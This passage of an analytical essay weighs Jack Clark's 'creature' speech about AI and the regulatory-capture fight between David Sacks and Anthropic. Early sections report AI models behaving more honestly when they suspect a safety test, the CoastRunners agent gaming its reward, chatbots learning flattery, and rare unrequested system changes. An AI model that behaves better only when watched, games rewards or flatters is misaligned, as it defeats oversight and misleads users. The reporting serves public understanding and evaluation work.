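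A more practical worry is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a safety test, so the test may not predict what it will do when nobody is testing it. Apollo found that in at least some cases Sonnet 4.5 was more honest when its written reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and could not rule out that this partly explained why it deceived so rarely. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns inside the model that corresponded to such suspicions, misbehaviour rose in some cases, but the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Two days after Clark published the speech, Anthropic declined to report full results from a set of blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for its next model, Haiku 4.5. In the passage Willison copied, Anthropic says the model often recognised the tests,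 so the company didn't trust them to show what would happen in a real emergency.

### The boat that never finished the race

Clark's older example dates from December 2016, when he and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI. The company had trained an AI agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries things, receives a numerical reward and gradually does more of whatever raised it. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

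The learning itself had worked correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a boat collects 300 points on its way around the course, which takes two minutes and ends the game, while circling in the lagoon earns 30 points every ten seconds, or 360 in two minutes. A 100-point bonus for finishing would make racing the better choice if the game always stopped after two minutes. But if the boat can stay in the lagoon, it passes 400 points within another twenty seconds, and given enough time it would overtake any fixed bonus.

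Google DeepMind (2020) explained that designers often add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn, but these can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version, every position on the course has a value, and the agent earns only the change in value as it moves. The boat would gain points for going forward and lose them for going back, so a full circle would add up to zero.

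Clark told his audience that there was no difference between the boat and a language model trained on a reward that correlates with being helpful. He was right about the mechanism. Nobody can write down helpfulness as a formula, so developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people like agreement. The same issue of Import AI covers a study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, in which 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality, although these answers left them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel. A model trained on such ratings will learn to flatter because flattery earns a higher reward, which is also why the boat learned to circle.

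But the boat learned only from its score, whereas a chatbot first learns to imitate an enormous amount of human writing and then learns from people's judgments of its answers. In their post, Clark and Amodei had suggested human demonstrations and human feedback as remedies for the boat's behaviour, and guessed that very little feedback might have been enough. These remedies have partly worked. The boat failed at its task completely, whereas a chatbot usually does what the user wanted and goes wrong mainly where people like something that isn't good for them. A chatbot's failures can be harder to see, though. Anyone watching the boat could see it was on fire, but a model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test may look fine to the people checking it.

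### Creature, tool or normal technology?

Some critics thought the word "creature" implied without justification that AI has a mind. Ingram quotes an X user who wrote that language models are engineered tools that predict the next piece of text, and that nobody calls air travel or stock markets mystical just because no single person can fully predict them. In the comments on Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness* (2025), the philosopher Patrick Lin compared AI to a mirror that reflects people's own words, and called its apparent agency "a sophisticated mirage". Lin argued that language models can only shuffle symbols in prescribed ways. Another philosopher, David Wallace, replied that humans can only shuffle "neuroelectric excitations" in prescribed ways, so this limit can't show that humans have minds and language models don't.

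Clark had anticipated part of this objection. In a preamble to the published text, he wrote that his feelings and policy ideas did not depend on whether a model was self-aware or only acting like a person, because either way something was happening inside it that nobody could fully explain or predict. That defends most of his argument, since flattery and honesty that depends on being tested cause trouble whether or not the model has a mind. Stock markets are also an awkward example for his critic, because governments handle their unpredictability partly by forcing companies to publish data. But the preamble doesn't defend Clark's claim about successors. He said that the system is increasingly self-aware and "therefore" will come to think about how it wants to be designed. A model that only acted out such wishes could do as much damage as one that had them, but remarks about implausible tests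 are very weak evidence of either.

Clark's choice between a creature and a simple machine is also a false one. Airliners and nuclear reactors are machines, and the people who run them inspect them obsessively. Clark said that anyone who doesn't believe in the creature is "guaranteed to lose", but someone could reject the word and still support every measure he proposed. Days later, on X, he argued for transparency by pointing out that food, medicine and aircraft have labels. *Do we have to train AI as a creature*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a practical reason to prefer "tool". Its author runs workshops on healthy technology use and finds that the word helps people separate good uses of AI from bad ones. But "tool" suggests something that does what its makers intended, which doesn't describe a chatbot that encourages a man in a manic episode to sell everything.

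Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had made a more thorough case against Clark's view some months earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, leaving time for ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. They also discuss the boat, and think agents designed to maximise a single score would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, and an agent like the boat would fail early. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show this.

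This argument answers the boat example well, because no company would have put that boat to work. It is less convincing about Sonnet 4.5. Earning trust on minor tasks works only if a system's behaviour under observation predicts its later behaviour, and Apollo's findings cast doubt on that. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals. Anthropic did so, with fairly reassuring results, but it also found that the model had behaved better in some cases because it suspected a test. The two sides are closer on policy than the metaphors suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also want more transparency, which they say helps whichever view of AI is right.

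### A year later

Clark had asked where AI development would be in one or two years. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its production codebase, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026).

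These are the company's own numbers, and Clark co-wrote the report that contains the first two. They also measure activity better than progress, since writing eight times as much code doesn't mean doing eight times as much research. Scientific American quoted the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who complained that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train" about self-improving AI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) and cautioned that surveys of this kind rarely get well-calibrated answers. But METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all of the work.

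Clark was right about the direction, and the speed is hard to reconcile with adoption that takes decades, at least inside a company that makes the technology and has every reason to use it. But Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI's role in AI development to grow gradually, with no single moment of takeoff, and that prediction still stands. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Clark co-wrote, says that AI cannot yet design and develop its own successor without people. In May 2026, Clark put the chance that an AI will train a more powerful successor without human involvement at 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He told Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that if anything the trend would speed up.

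Models still behave oddly in tests. Anthropic reported in its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Sonnet 5 was also less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 and took fewer risks on its own initiative. These results are better than Clark's talk of "more and more complicated goals" would suggest.

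Models also misbehave outside tests. Anthropic checked about a tenth of the coding actions Sonnet 4.5 took while staff tried it out before release. Very rarely, the model wrote code with weaker security than intended or made changes to an internal system without an explicit request, and it did not try to hide this. Such checks matter more for Sonnet 5, because good test results are weaker evidence about a model that can tell when it is being tested.

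## Was David Sacks right to call it regulatory capture?

On 14 October 2025, the day after Clark published his talk, David Sacks shared Clark's post about it on X. Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as Lee reports in *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025). He added that the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was "damaging" startups. The investors Marc Andreessen and Keith Rabois backed him. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

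Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. This can happen without anyone lying or taking a bribe, most simply through fixed costs. Say a law forces every AI developer to employ a compliance team that costs $2 million a year. A startup with $10 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on the team. Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $7 billion a year in October 2025, would spend about 0.03%, and might think that worth paying if the law drove out a few competitors.

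Sacks claimed that Anthropic's fear is insincere, that the company wants to hold back rivals, that it is the main cause of state regulation, and that startups are being harmed. Each claim needs its own evidence, because whether a company is sincere doesn't determine whether it hurts startups.

### Is the fear sincere?

Anthropic has an obvious motive to exaggerate. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, many of the AI industry's harshest critics would agree with Sacks that talk like Clark's is self-serving, because it makes AI companies seem more valuable and powerful. But people who have watched Clark closely tend to believe him. Drawing on years of weighing corporate claims, Albergotti (2025) concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Samuel Hammond, an economist at the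 right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, also defended Clark.

These are judgments of Clark's character, and his conduct is better evidence. He warned about language models in 2019, before Anthropic existed, and later admitted in print that the harms had come more slowly than he expected. He would have had little reason to publish that if he had been fearmongering.

An accusation from the opposite side also counts in Clark's favour. Samin, the safety advocate who attacked Clark over the RAISE Act, claims that Clark talks about alignment in public but sounds much like OpenAI's lobbyists on existential risk when he meets government officials. Samin's only support for this is to tell readers to ask the officials. If he is right, Clark was toning down his warnings to the people who write the rules, which would be inconsistent with a strategy based on fear-mongering.

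Anthropic is more vulnerable to the charge of hypocrisy. Albergotti quotes the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepts that Anthropic's employees are worried but says that by building AI anyway, they make it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. That objection is serious, but it depends on their fear being real.

Sacks later gave up most of this claim. Within a week he wrote that the "real issue" was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states", a charge of ideology rather than greed. On the All-In podcast in March 2026, he said the company might have acted for ideological reasons, but that it was still "a form of regulatory capture" because such rules help big companies and create barriers that newcomers can't overcome. The conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026) published the remarks.

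This is a better argument than the one he started with. The economist Bruce Yandle called the pattern "bootleggers and Baptists": Baptists backed bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers profited from the bans. Andreessen had applied the phrase to AI in a 2023 essay. If the pattern applies here, Anthropic would profit from regulation even if Clark is sincere in supporting it.

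### Would the rules hold back rivals?

Whether Anthropic stood to profit from regulation depends on what it was asking for. In a statement on 21 October, Amodei pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of it to protect startups. He added that Anthropic had tens of thousands of startups as customers, so damaging them "makes no sense". Clark had already written on X that simple rules with thresholds could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He also said that working with startups had changed the company's views on regulation and convinced it that a federal standard was important, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*.

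The point about customers is weaker than it looks, because startups that build apps on Claude pay Anthropic but startups that train their own large models compete with it. Anthropic could do well with many customers and no new competitors. The exemption is a much better answer because it protects both kinds of startup.

SB 53 was also a poor way for Anthropic to burden its biggest rivals, because fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Most of the law's duties apply only to large companies, and Anthropic was one of the smaller of these in 2025. The hypothetical $2 million team would cost Anthropic 0.03% of its revenue, but it would cost Google's parent company, which took in about $350 billion in 2024, less than 0.001%.

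Sacks could have made a narrower charge that is harder to dismiss. Anthropic already published a safety framework and long system cards, so a transparency law would force its competitors to do work it had already done. It also stood to gain from its reputation for being careful. But this would give it an advantage over other large developers, not over startups. The charge is also not very damning, because a law that benefits a company may still be a good one, just as a clean-water law may be good even though it benefits a factory that already filters its waste water.

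Anthropic openly wanted to hold rivals back on chips. In his statement, Amodei argued that the real risk to American leadership was "filling the PRC's data centers with US chips". Chinese companies make many of the free models that startups can use instead of paying for Claude, so tighter export controls could help Anthropic commercially as well as serve the national-security purpose it gives for them. But Anthropic had also lost revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, which makes it harder to explain its position on China by profit alone.

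### Did Anthropic cause the state laws?

The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation is the weakest of the four. Gizmodo found little evidence for it, and the history of the bills is evidence against it. Anthropic never formally supported SB 1047, Clark criticised the RAISE Act in public, and the company endorsed SB 53 only after its last amendments. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, two months before Anthropic announced its position on SB 1047. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, defended the company, but he was hardly neutral because it had endorsed one of them.

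Anthropic did help keep state regulation possible by opposing the ten-year moratorium. But the Senate rejected the moratorium almost unanimously, and one AI company can't take the credit or the blame for a margin that large.

Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, blamed a wider group. He said an "AI safety industrial complex", traditionally allied with the left, was trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through its influence in California, as Nolan reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025). This is closer to the truth, since the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. But it did so openly, and legislators debated the bill for months. Anthropic's reluctance to support SB 1047 also suggests that it wasn't directing the movement.

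None of the three frontier bills was in force when Sacks posted, so they could not have been "damaging" startups through compliance costs. Even SB 53 would not take effect until January 2026. Investors might have been nervous about what was coming, but Sacks named no startup in his post that had lost money or closed.

### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and think most AI-specific regulation does harm. They can drop the accusation of bad faith and still have a strong case, because regulation causes the same delay whether the fear behind it is sincere or feigned. An honest regulator who holds up a useful medical model for six months makes patients wait as long as a corrupt regulator would. Sacks thinks only China has the talent, resources and expertise to beat the US in AI, so he sees every delay as help for China.

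Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who hosts the All-In podcast with Sacks, warned about the cost of complying with fifty state regimes. Exemptions reduce this cost but don't remove it, because a startup still needs someone to check that it is exempt in each state and to notice when a legislature changes the terms. At a hypothetical $20,000 a year per state, that comes to $1 million a year, which a large company could easily afford but a startup might otherwise spend on several engineers. Investors also know from the start that a successful startup will eventually cross the thresholds.

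In an op-ed, *The Case for Big Action to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, Palihapitiya called federal oversight necessary to keep people safe and to scale the technology sustainably. Clark and Amodei also prefer one federal standard, so they disagree with him mainly about what states should do until Congress acts. Clark said the federal government "doesn't have a track record of moving particularly quickly" on big policy packages.

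Krishnan also thought the safety groups knew too little about how people use AI. He urged them to talk to "people in the real world" who use, sell and adopt it, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, a TechCrunch report. His criticism has some merit. A specialist in biological weapons may be good at imagining how a model could help a terrorist but not know what a small manufacturer loses when a tool arrives a year late. Accidents also get more public attention than products that were never built. An agency that hears mainly from specialists in catastrophe will therefore tend to be too cautious, even if they are all honest.

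Clark had given the accelerationists some of their material. He said on X that he wanted to avoid the "reactive, restrictive regulatory approach" that had hurt the nuclear industry. An accelerationist would reply that sincere fear of accidents did much to produce that approach, and that speeches about mysterious creatures could do the same for AI. Even Amodei later complained, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had used off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and he wrote that a backlash was inevitable. He didn't mention Clark, but Clark's description of AI as a creature uses much the same kind of language.

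SB 53, which Anthropic supported in 2025, hardly delays anything, because developers don't need an official's permission to release a model. The arguments about queues and lost time apply to licensing, which Clark had opposed, and would apply to SB 53 only if transparency rules tend to grow into licensing. Clark's ratchet argument gives a reason to worry about that, though he expected good information to make drastic rules less likely.

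### Who had captured whom?

Sacks's opponents accused him of regulatory capture in turn. Industry can shape policy for its own benefit by blocking rules as well as by writing them, and several of the people fighting AI regulation had jobs in the government or friends there. Sacks was a part-time "special government employee" who still had his venture firm, Craft Ventures. The firm said it had sold large parts of its AI and crypto holdings. But Gizmodo reported that in July 2025 it backed a $22 million funding round for Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors, and that the announcement mentioned Sacks's White House role. Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's side with the word "Indeed", owned a competing AI company. 404 Media found it hard to accept the complaint about Anthropic from men who had influenced AI policy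 by "working for the president directly".

These facts establish a conflict of interest. They don't prove that Sacks wrote the post to help his investments, and they have no bearing on whether state laws hurt startups. The same caution applies to Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and one of Anthropic's best-known defenders. He called the company "one of the good guys", and he is a partner at Greylock, which has invested in Anthropic.

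Political spending is easier to compare than motives. Fortune (2025) reported in August that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing a $100 million political network, Leading the Future, to support AI-friendly politicians. It operates mainly through a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Anthropic later funded Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours AI safeguards and also has super PACs.

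| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own federal lobbying | $3.1 million | over $3.5 million |
| Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | none | $20 million |
| Money raised by the Leading the Future super PAC | $50.3 million | about $25 million |

The lobbying figures come from the company's disclosures. Legilist lists them by quarter, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) updates them to June 2026. NOTUS reports the 2025 total from the super PAC's federal filing. All $25 million in contributions to the PAC in the first quarter of 2026 came from Andreessen Horowitz, according to Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

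When Sacks accused Anthropic of a sophisticated strategy to capture regulation on 14 October 2025, Leading the Future, the political fund on his side of the argument, had raised about twenty times as much as Anthropic had spent on federal lobbying that year. Anthropic had spent about $2.3 million. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz had given the fund $25 million, and Brockman and his wife had given another $25 million, according to Citation Needed's tracker, *Leading the Future*. Public First Action did not exist until November.

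The comparison is rough, because lobbyists' salaries and election advertisements buy different things. Federal disclosures also leave out lobbying in Sacramento and Albany, where legislators wrote the bills. And a small budget can't show that Anthropic's intentions were good. Still, the figures make it implausible that Anthropic was a dominant company buying rules that the rest of the industry was too weak to resist.

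Anthropic has since become a much bigger spender. Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift to Public First Action in July 2026, and said that neither gift could be used to influence any candidate's election. That restriction is weaker than it sounds, because a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Anthropic's executives and employees also gave much of the $3.4 million that the Public First super PAC raised that spring, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Amodei gave $1 million of his own to a super PAC that favours regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*.

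The two sides opposed each other in the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. Public First Action's Democratic arm put $450,000 toward supporting him in February, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million against him, more than it spent for or against anybody else. This spending came after Sacks's post, so it can't be evidence of what Anthropic was doing in 2025. Public First Action's spending may partly be a response to Leading the Future.

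### The argument in 2026

By the end of March 2026, Sacks had left his job as czar and become co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. That month he accused Anthropic of wanting a "permissioning regime", in which companies would need federal approval to release models or sell chips abroad.

By June the administration had itself begun to limit the release of frontier models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model and relaxed them after about two weeks. On the day the department told Anthropic it was relaxing them, OpenAI announced that it was withholding the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as Kahn reports in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (2026). Officials who had no interest in protecting Anthropic from competition had evidently decided that some models were too dangerous to release freely.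 This shows that people can want control over frontier models without wanting to protect an AI company's profits, though it doesn't prove that Clark was sincere a year earlier or that SB 53 was a good law.

Anthropic's demands also grew. In July the company said transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should be able to slow or block deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. According to Capital Brief, Amodei wanted mandatory safety tests for "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed".

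In August Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture on his podcast. Amodei replied on X that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. In the argument that followed, Sacks warned that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, sided with Amodei. He conceded that restaurant chains probably find it easier to comply with food-safety rules than small restaurants do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. This comparison is a little too comforting, because an AI agency could delay a company's new model while foreign rivals release theirs, and health inspectors don't usually cause that kind of delay.

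Sacks's charge fits Anthropic in 2026 better than it did when he first made it. A testing rule based on a model's abilities could apply to a small laboratory with a highly capable open model, whatever its revenue, unless the rule exempted small companies. A power to block releases is also close to the licensing that Clark argued against in 2024. An accelerationist can fairly say that transparency turned out to be a first step toward stricter regulation.

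But Anthropic's later demand doesn't prove that it had a plan earlier, and the company had a new reason for the demand. It said that Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected cybersecurity defenders in 2026, had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.
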